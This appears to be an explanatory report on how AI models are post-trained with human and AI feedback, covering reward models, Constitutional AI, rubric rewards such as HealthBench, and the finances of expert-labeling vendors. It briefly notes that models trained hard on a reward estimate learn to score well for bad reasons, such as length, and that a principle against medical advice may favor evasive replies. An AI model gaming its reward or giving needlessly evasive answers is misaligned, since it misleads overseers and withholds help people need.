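# Paid human experts and AI feedback in the training of AI models

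## How people and AI models give feedback in training

Expert labeling is paid work in which people with professional or academic training write, grade or correct the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists do this work, often through data vendors such as Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Scale AI, which recruit the experts and sell what they produce. AI feedback, in which a model grades or corrects what a model has written, is a much cheaper source of judgments. Developers use both sources in the stage of a model's development called post-training.

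A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Post-training, the next stage, shapes how the model answers and acts.

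Suppose a user asks, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The right answer depends on the user's health and how often they would take ibuprofen. For many people, an occasional tablet does no harm. Regular use can push blood pressure back up, and the combination can cause kidney injury in someone who has weak kidneys or also takes a diuretic. A model that has completed only the first stage of training might respond with three more questions in the style of a patients' forum.

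### Example answers, comparisons and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), sets out the sequence of training steps that later methods modify. Their model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT.

People first write example answers. A labeler reads the ibuprofen question and writes the reply the model should give. The model then learns to predict that reply word by word, much as it did with web text. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions a user gives a model) for this step.

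The model now answers questions, though not always well. In the next step, it produces several replies to the same question and a labeler ranks them. One reply to the ibuprofen question might be a flat yes, another might include the warning about kidneys, and a third might refuse to discuss medicines. OpenAI showed its labelers between four and nine replies at a time. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a single ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. This step covered 33,000 prompts.

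Those comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which reads a question and a reply and outputs a single number. The gap between two numbers stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one reply to the other. If r is the score, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that labelers are equally likely to pick either one. If the reply with the kidney warning scores 2 and the flat yes scores 1, it predicts that labelers will pick the warning about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies labelers chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The adjustment is largest when the reward model gave a high probability to the rejected reply.

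In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It also penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the score is only an estimate of what people like, and enough training on it will produce replies that score well for bad reasons. On the ibuprofen question, the score could rise because the replies were right about the kidneys or just because they were longer.

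The method worked well by the standards of the time. Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Medical knowledge was not among the stated criteria. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy, roughly matching the agreement between two labelers. The reward model could also reproduce gaps in the labelers' knowledge. If none of them knew that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of someone taking lisinopril, the reward model would probably have learned to favor whichever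 reply read better.

### Rewards that a program can compute

The first automated substitute, the verifiable reward, replaces the reward model with a mechanical check where possible. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the reply, compares it with 77, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same problems. Lambert and co-workers named the method in 2024. With OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, it then became a central part of training for models that reason at length before they answer.

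Nobody judges the replies here, but someone still has to supply the problems and the checks. Many problems are useless for training because the model solves them every time or never, so its attempts all earn the same score and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Several developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of its attempts. As the model improves, some of these problems become too easy, and the developer needs harder ones.

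The ibuprofen question has no single answer, like 77, that a program can check. A developer can turn it into a question that does, such as which of four painkillers a patient on lisinopril with poor kidney function should avoid. The developer can also use a looser check. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes one in which an expert writes a reference answer to each question and a model scores the reply against it. The reply can then be worded in any way, though the scoring model introduces some noise.

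Either way, the reward depends on the final answer, which leaves out a good deal in medicine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) treats many clinical decisions as the end of a chain of questions and checks, so the right choice of drug may depend on whether anyone first looked into kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that guesses "avoid ibuprofen" earns the same reward as one that asked about the kidneys first, even though the same guess may be wrong for the next patient.

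### Constitutional AI

The other substitute still relies on judgments, but a model makes them. Its early form comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues observed that the sequence above already relied partly on a model's judgment, since a model gives the score during reinforcement learning. But that model had learned from tens of thousands of human labels, and they wanted to see how far a short list of written principles could replace those labels. They called the list a constitution and wrote 16 principles about harm for each of the method's two stages.

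The researchers started with a model trained from human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its reply, and then to rewrite the reply without the harm. The rewritten version called the break-in an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model criticised and revised its reply to each prompt four times, each time using a principle chosen at random. The researchers then trained a new model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful replies. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, criticising a reply before revising it made little difference.

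In the second stage, a model replaced people in comparing replies. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each prompt. A feedback model then received the prompt, the two replies marked A and B, and a principle for choosing the less harmful one. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each letter, not just its choice, so the data reflected how close each comparison was. As before, they trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning.

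Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with AI labels only for harmlessness. They trained their reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. They expected that the human helpfulness labels could eventually be replaced too, but they did not try it.

The researchers also relied on people to test whether the method had worked. In more than 18,000 comparisons, crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the instructions behind the older human labels probably led workers to reward evasive replies, whereas crowdworkers in the new tests were told to prefer replies that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this change in instructions rather than from the model being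 a better judge.

One principle in *Claude's Constitution*, a list Anthropic published soon after it first released its assistant Claude, applies almost word for word to the ibuprofen question. It tells the model to choose the reply that least gives an impression of medical authority and that offers no medical advice, though it allows general discussion of medicine. A feedback model following it would pick "these two can interact, so ask your pharmacist" over the flat yes. It would quite possibly also pick that reply over a correct and specific one about kidneys and diuretics. The model can apply this principle by judging tone, without knowing any pharmacology. Factual accuracy is mostly a matter of helpfulness, which Bai and colleagues left to people to judge.

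### The three jobs in "labeling"

The word "labeling" covers three jobs, which can be split among different people or AI models. The first is to set the task, which here means writing the ibuprofen question and choosing the details that make it hard. The second is to state what counts as a good reply, for example that it must ask about kidney disease and suggest a safer painkiller. The third is to apply that standard to an actual reply, for example by checking whether it asks about kidney disease.

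| Method | Who set the tasks | Who stated the standard | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's customers and the labelers | Researchers, in written instructions that left room for the labelers' own judgment | About 40 contractors, then a reward model that imitated them |
| Verifiable reward in mathematics | Whoever wrote the problems | Whoever wrote the answer key | A program |
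| Constitutional AI (harmlessness) | Crowdworkers, and a model that imitated their prompts | Researchers, in written principles | A model |

Automation took over the third job most completely. It took over only part of the first. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts that Bai and colleagues used to draw out harmful replies in the first stage, and a model wrote the other 140,335. People still did the second job, but it involved very little work, just a few dozen sentences that the researchers admit they chose in an ad hoc way.

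The division of work between people and models is not fixed. Many developers now write a separate rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each task, and models can draft these too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technique, distinguishes writing a rubric from grading with it. The distinction is useful because a rubric can be badly written or a grader can misapply a sound one, and fixing one fault does not fix the other.

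The price gap is widest for the third job. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgment from a model costs less than a cent. At those rates, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least about $183,000 from people and under $1,830 from a model. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but share a bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a shared bias.

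Lambert expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and reports that companies regard their human data as a major competitive advantage. He adds that nobody has properly studied what the human data contributes. AI feedback costs about a hundredth as much as human feedback, which should have shifted a lot of spending to AI, yet AI companies pay people more than they did before.

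## The market for expert training data

Nobody publishes a total for what AI developers spend on expert labeling. Most data vendors are private companies, so outsiders learn about their sales from chief executives, investor documents and unnamed people close to a deal. News reports usually give these sales as a gross run rate.

Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the part that the vendor passes on to its experts. Mercor counts its sales this way, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told TechCrunch that Surge AI and Scale AI do the same (Temkin, 2025, *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*). The most detailed figures for Mercor come from company documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026). According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology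 outlet Zhidongxi (2026), about two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend, but a poor guide to how much money the vendor makes.

A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts the company's run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor's actual revenue for that year was about $360 million, because its sales had been far smaller in the spring. (The $360 million is calculated from the documents, which show revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than for all of 2025.) A run rate also assumes that customers will keep ordering at the same pace, which is less safe to assume about a vendor whose projects start and stop at short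 notice than about a software company with annual subscriptions.

Adding up vendors' revenues can also count the same spending twice, because vendors sometimes buy from each other. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025). Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer paid Scale $100 for an hour of an engineer's work, Scale paid Mercor $75 of that, and Mercor paid the engineer $50. Scale would report $100 of gross revenue and Mercor $75, for a total of $175, although the developer spent only $100. Handshake, now one of Mercor's main rivals, noticed the demand for experts when established data vendors came to it for people.

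### From crowd work to professional work

Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace in 2005. People labeled pictures, transcribed recordings or answered surveys for a few cents a task, and Amazon counted more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Dzieza and Field credit the marketplace with enabling the enormous datasets that proved the worth of machine learning in the early 2010s. Scale began in 2016 and refined the approach for developers of self-driving cars. Its workers used a platform called Remotasks to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

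Rating a chatbot's answers is harder than finding a stop sign in an image. After the launch of ChatGPT, developers needed many such ratings, including ratings of medical advice that only someone with medical training could judge. The two large suppliers were Scale and Surge. Edwin Chen started Surge in 2020 after working at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where the labels he received from vendors were full of mistakes by poorly paid people who lacked the relevant background. Surge recruited more selectively and paid around $30 an hour. Chen took no outside investment and still owns 75% of the company, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. By 2024 Surge had overtaken Scale, with reported revenue of more than $1 billion against Scale's $870 million.

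Scale wanted those 1,200 engineers because AI developers had started teaching their chatbots to write code. Mercor, then about a year old, was a staffing agency that used language models to read résumés and interview candidates. It mostly found overseas engineers for startups. When the engineers it had recruited for Scale complained about missed pay, Foody decided to sell directly to AI developers. Mercor's experts now include doctors, lawyers, bankers and consultants as well as programmers.

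Several of its competitors also started out in recruitment. Handshake had run a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014, with some 20 million users, many of whom had advanced degrees. It opened its AI business in early 2025, and a few months later that business had a gross run rate of only $5 million to $10 million, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026). Turing was a staffing agency until OpenAI approached it in 2022. Micro1 used AI to vet software engineers for employers before it moved into training data, and its run rate rose from $10 million to $100 million during 2025. All of these companies already had a list of qualified people and a way of vetting them, and AI developers need both to recruit many specialists, such as cardiologists, at short notice.

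Snorkel AI, by contrast, began with software that labeled data by statistical methods, so that customers needed less human work. Researchers from Stanford's AI laboratory founded the company in 2019, and in 2025 it switched to selling finished datasets. It now relies on tens of thousands of experts, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. The software labeled examples that customers already had, whereas the experts write new problems for reinforcement learning, and reviewers check models' answers against criteria that can run to several pages.

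General labeling declined over the same years. The market value of Appen, an Australian annotation company, fell 97%, from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025. Five customers (Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon) brought in 80% of its revenue, so losing even one threatened the business. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to the notice on its site, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

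Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, who has worked on the platform since 2008 and organizes its workers, told CNBC that it had been in decline for years, as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors. The Next Web notes that researchers in Switzerland estimated in 2023 that as many as 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to help with their work, so customers who paid for human judgment may well have received AI output instead.

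Some of the money that developers now pay experts may previously have gone to crowds. If so, the growth of companies like Mercor overstates the growth in developers' total spending on crowds and experts. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because Appen's 97% loss was in market value, which is a poor guide to its sales. Dzieza and Field report that developers are still buying the older kinds of data. Chen told them that the new kinds are "almost complementary" to the old, though Surge sells both and has a commercial reason to say so.

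### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC that the stake came without voting power (republished in Newsio, 2025). This did not reassure Scale's other customers, who compete with Meta, because an order for training data reveals much about what a developer wants its next model to do. Scale itself makes this point when explaining why it refuses to sell to Chinese companies. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) writes that such data carries the priorities of the developers that ordered it.

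Many of those customers took their orders to Scale's competitors. Outlook Business (2025) reports that demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight, and that Turing, Invisible Technologies and Labelbox also saw a surge in business from clients wary of Meta. Mercor's run rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (September 2025) suggests that customers leaving Scale were part of the reason. According to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*, Scale laid off 200 employees in July, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

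Even so, by September Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, could name Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as current customers. In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) reports that its revenue was the highest ever and that its data business did best in the second half and had become profitable. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) gives a run rate of $1 billion for the whole company, including a fast-growing business that builds AI applications for companies and governments. That is about half the $2 billion in revenue Scale had projected for 2025.

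Scale's rivals Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 together probably took in about $500 million in 2025. The missing billion in orders that Scale had counted on could account for all of it, so the boom of 2025 may have been partly a change of supplier. Customers leaving Scale do not explain the growth in 2026. The run rates of Mercor and Handshake rose by about $2.7 billion together between the start of the year and the latest reports, if Sacra's estimate for Mercor is right. That is more than Scale's remaining customers could have been spending with it.

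Scale has since moved further from the AI developers. In July 2026 it appointed former Google Cloud chief operating officer Francis deSouza as its chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the choice as a turn toward business customers. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that works with AI laboratories, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business.

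### The latest figures

The most recent figures for the five vendors cover different periods, and only one of them comes from company accounts.

| Vendor | Latest figure | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross revenue | First half of 2026 | Company documents, in The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion gross run rate | End of October 2026 | Outside estimate by Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion revenue | 2025 | Moreau, who gives no source |
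| Scale AI | $1 billion run rate, including AI applications | Reported in February 2026 | Heath |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion gross run rate, AI training only | 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances, in The Information |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million run rate | September 2026 | Its chief executive, quoted by Deutscher |

Handshake has grown fastest in percentage terms, with its run rate rising roughly a hundredfold or more in a year from a very small start, but Mercor has added more in dollars. Mercor's gross revenue two years earlier was $10 million, according to The Information. Foody announced in July that the run rate had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). That is about $167 million for the month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year, which is plausible for a company growing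 this fast.

Sacra's $3 billion estimate for October is harder to reconcile with Mercor's own figures. In November, Mercor said it paid experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If experts receive 60% to 70% of gross revenue, as Sacra estimates, $4 million a day implies a run rate of $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion. To reach $3 billion, Mercor would have to pay experts around $5 million a day or more. "More than $4 million" could mean that much, but the lower run rate is safer to use.

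Dzieza and Field report that Handshake's AI business had just passed a run rate of $150 million in November 2025, while The Information gives $550 million for January 2026. Sales may have more than tripled in two months, or the first figure may exclude the experts' share, which Dzieza and Field do not specify. If it does, and Handshake kept a third of what customers paid, as Mercor does, the $150 million would correspond to $450 million gross, and the increase would be much smaller.

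Surge is growing more slowly than Mercor, though from a much larger base. Its revenue rose by less than 40%, from more than $1 billion in 2024 to $1.4 billion in 2025, while Mercor's multiplied many times over.

In some cases, valuations have risen even faster than sales. Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in February 2025, $10 billion that October and $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised $750 million. An undisclosed part of that $750 million went to employees who sold their shares. Surge discussed raising money at a $15 billion valuation in mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE (July 2025), and later talks reached $25 billion or more. Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation is about nine times its run rate. A Chinese vendor with $30 million in orders reached a valuation of $1 billion, and Osawa compares it to Surge in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Valuations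 depend on expected future sales, so they are weak evidence of how much expert work developers are buying today.

### A few large customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with younger companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Foody has compared Mercor's dependence on a few buyers to that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers.

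Buyers this large can leave quickly because all the AI developers use several data vendors at once. Meta paused its work with Mercor after attackers breached Mercor's systems in March 2026, and had not resumed it by July. Mercor kept growing, as its June run rate shows, but OpenAI or Anthropic might be harder to replace. Mercor tells investors that foundation-model companies will bring in less than a third of its revenue by 2030, because ordinary businesses will start buying tests and training for their own models.

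Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers. Scale said on December 5, 2026, that it refuses to sell to Chinese developers and has turned down revenue as a result.

### The size of the whole trade

The only widely used figure for the whole market comes from Dzieza and Field, who put developers' spending on training data at over $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. They write that there are no good statistics and that the number rests on rough estimates by investors and industry insiders. They do not name these people or explain how the estimates were made, and investors in data vendors benefit when the market looks large.

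As a rough check on the $10 billion figure, the vendors' own figures for 2025 add up to about $3 billion: $1.4 billion for Surge, about $1 billion for Scale, $360 million for Mercor, and perhaps $300 million for Handshake, Micro1 and Snorkel combined. The true sum is probably lower, because some of Scale's revenue came from AI applications and any orders between vendors are counted twice. The other $7 billion would have to come from Turing, Invisible, Labelbox and the many smaller vendors, from sellers of training environments (the simulated software in which models practice tasks), and from experts whom developers hire themselves. This is possible, but Dzieza and Field describe Scale and Surge as the two major suppliers of human ratings, and it is not obvious who else would earn that much. The $10 billion figure may be too high, or it may include kinds of data that have little to do with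 experts.

The growth since then is easier to establish than the total. The latest figures for Mercor, Surge, Scale, Handshake and Snorkel add up to between about $5.8 billion and $6.8 billion a year, depending on whether Mercor's June run rate or Sacra's estimate for October is used. This sum mixes annual revenue with run rates, so it overstates what the five companies will have received in 2026. Even so, it is around twice the sum for 2025, and the one figure that comes from company accounts, Mercor's $614 million in six months, also suggests growth.

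### Hours, pay and employment status

The experts' share of the $614 million, two thirds, is about $409 million. Mercor has said its experts earn more than $95 an hour on average. At $95, the experts' share would pay for about 4.3 million hours of work in six months, equivalent to about 4,100 people working full time. At $85, a figure from earlier company disclosures, it would pay for 4.8 million hours. People who do this work say that writing a single rubric often takes ten hours or more. At that rate, 4.3 million hours would be enough for at most about 430,000 rubrics if the experts did nothing else.

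Very few of these people can be working full time. Mercor has said that around 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, according to *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article by The Verge and New York Magazine. Spread across 30,000 people, 4.3 million hours in half a year comes to about five and a half hours a week each. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network who are "getting paid" to train models. Five million people sharing the same hours would have worked less than an hour each over the half year, so most of them must have signed up but be doing little or no paid work.

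Hourly rates are high compared with earlier labeling work. One general listing, Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140 an hour, compared with about $30 at Surge and a few cents a task on Mechanical Turk. By November 2026, Mercor was reporting an "average contracted rate" of $90 an hour, which does not indicate how many hours of work an expert will get. Its *Investment Banking Expert* listing stays open whether or not there is a matching project. Mercor explains that projects start on short notice and that it draws on people who have already applied. This suits customers who need many bankers quickly, but the bankers cannot plan around it.

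Many of the experts take the work because they have lost better work or cannot find it. *You Could Be Next* opens with Katya, a former freelance journalist who went to graduate school and then into content marketing, where AI had automated much of the work. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour that led her to Mercor. The article describes software engineers, graphic designers and writers competing for short jobs in which they act out the careers they had hoped to have. In August 2025, Handshake found that job postings on its original site had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%. By then it was also offering its users work in AI training. A weak job market may be one reason vendors can find so many qualified people so quickly, and a stronger one could make the same expertise scarcer or more expensive.

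Workers in California are suing both Scale and Surge for unpaid wages and for misclassifying them as independent contractors rather than employees. Five Mercor contractors have sued over personal data that they say the March 2026 breach exposed. The misclassification cases could change the business more, because employees in California are entitled to overtime pay and other protections that contractors do not get. If the courts side with the workers, vendors will have to charge AI developers more for each hour of expert work or keep less of the money.

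## How expert work is turned into automated rewards

In much of the expert labeling that AI developers now buy, an expert writes instructions for grading any answer to a particular question, rather than grading individual answers. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's output, applies those instructions each time the model in training attempts the question. The resulting grades are AI feedback based on a standard set by a human expert.

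### From a rubric to a reward

The expert usually writes the instructions as a rubric. Suppose a pharmacist writes one for the ibuprofen question. The criteria below are invented, but they follow the format of HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation or harmful suggestions (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

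The model then writes three answers. Answer A explains the risks to blood pressure and kidneys and suggests acetaminophen, but does not mention that an occasional tablet is usually fine. Answer B recommends acetaminophen and tells the user to ask a pharmacist about the rest. Answer C says the two drugs are safe together and adds that regular use can raise blood pressure slightly.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
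|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that regular ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Met | | Met |
| Names kidney disease and diuretics as reasons for caution | +8 | Met | | |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as acetaminophen | +4 | Met | Met | |
| Says that an occasional tablet does most people no harm | +3 | | | |
| Calls the combination safe without any conditions | −8 | | | Met |
| **Total points** | | 17 | 4 | −3 |
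| **Score** | | 0.85 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The grader handles one criterion at a time. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, the grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides only whether the answer meets it. Three answers and five criteria therefore take 15 separate requests. A program then turns the results into a score:

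score = (points of all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points)

In symbols, if criterion j carries w_j points, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not,

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ max(w_j, 0).

The positive points in the example add up to 20, so answer A scores 17/20, or 0.85. The denominator leaves out negative points so that an answer with every merit and no faults scores exactly 1. Some versions of the formula raise negative scores to zero, including the one in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems summarize clinical evidence. Under that rule, answer C would score the same as a blank answer, even though a blank answer is safer.

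The score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

The average of the three scores is 0.30 and their standard deviation is about 0.41. Answer A is 0.55 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 1.33. Answer B gets −0.24 and answer C gets −1.09. The algorithm makes A more likely, B slightly less likely and C much less likely. It raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer, including any mistake that no criterion covers.

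If answer A had been just "yes, that's safe", it would have scored −0.40, the average would have dropped to −0.12, and the algorithm would have reinforced answer B. The model can start learning while most of its answers are poor, because an answer only has to beat the average. As its answers improve, the average rises, and the pharmacist does not have to change the rubric.

### The criteria in HealthBench

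AI companies keep the rubrics they train on secret, so HealthBench is one of the best public examples of the rubrics experts write. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Models generated some of them, and people trying to make a model fail produced others.

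The criteria are specific. In a conversation about an unresponsive neighbor, an answer earns points for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, according to *Feeding the machine*. That rubric has 16 more criteria. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a conversation that begins with a question from an emergency physician, where an answer loses credit for claiming that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine. Someone would need to know emergency medicine to see that a model might make this mistake and that it matters.

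According to Inspect Evals, a third of the criteria concern accuracy, 39% concern completeness, and 16% concern awareness of context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest cover communication and following instructions. A response about ibuprofen could therefore be accurate and still lose many points because it didn't include a question about the user's kidneys.

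Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a large part of HealthBench to grade the health summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were written for one conversation, and the rest came from a short list that many conversations share. About 30% described something an answer should avoid. OpenAI's physicians wrote these criteria before May 2025, and more than a year later OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could apply them to another company's product.

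*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language medical test, has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, compared with a median of 11 per conversation in HealthBench.

### Testing rubrics as rewards

OpenAI designed HealthBench to test models, not to train them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. Although they worked at Scale AI, most of their experiments used rubrics written by models.

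The researchers collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions from public datasets, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine and o3-mini the rubrics for science. Both models worked from the reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance, though experts had not necessarily written them. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150, because correcting too quickly has its own risks. The resulting rubric gives the most weight to using the right formula and recommending about 150, and less to explaining why the correction is partial. If the dose in the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would reward that wrong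 dose.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them using the rubrics in one of two ways. In the first, the grader marked each criterion separately, and a program added up the weights of the criteria the answer met. The formula differed slightly from HealthBench's because they worded the warnings positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and divided by the sum of all the weights. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

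They compared these with three simpler rewards: an unguided overall score from 1 to 10, the same score given with the reference answer in view, and a fixed list of generic criteria for every question. The rubric-guided overall score worked best. On HealthBench, it beat the unguided score by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Its advantage over grading with a reference answer was consistent but small. The generic list did worse than the specific rubrics because it missed what mattered in particular questions. Adding up separate marks is easier to inspect but worked less well than the rubric-guided overall score, possibly because the researchers had picked the weights by hand.

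A further experiment compared rubrics by physicians with rubrics by models. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| AI grader without guidance | 23.9% |
| AI grader with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI grader with a model's rubric, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
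| AI grader with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI grader with a model's rubric, written from reference answers | 35.9% |

Removing the reference answers lowered the score from 35.9% to 32.0%. Training with an unguided grader gave 23.9%, so rubrics written without any expert input accounted for about two thirds of the 12-point improvement, and the reference answers accounted for the rest. Without reference answers, GPT-4o wrote better rubrics than o3-mini, and the model trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%.

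The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model had written from reference answers, even though the test itself graded with physicians' rubrics. The gap of 1.1 points in the model's favor is too small to matter, because results for similar rubrics can differ by more than that. Elsewhere in the paper, rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers for the same training conversations produced a score of 37.2%. If the two kinds are about equally good, a developer could pay a doctor to write one excellent answer and have a model write the rubric, which would probably take less of the doctor's time.

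Human experience may matter more for the criteria that warn against mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria, the score did not change. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a model will make, so the model-written warnings were too vague to help.

Brendan Foody of Mercor is more skeptical of rubrics written by models. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk from 2026, Foody says that a model like Anthropic's Fable cannot reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, which would make the reward too noisy for training. Foody has a commercial interest in this view, since Mercor sells the work of human experts, but it does not contradict the results of Gunjal and colleagues. GPT-4o and o3-mini were much stronger than the small model they were helping to train,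 and Foody accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that people still wrote most rubrics as of January 2026.

### A rubric from 100 examples

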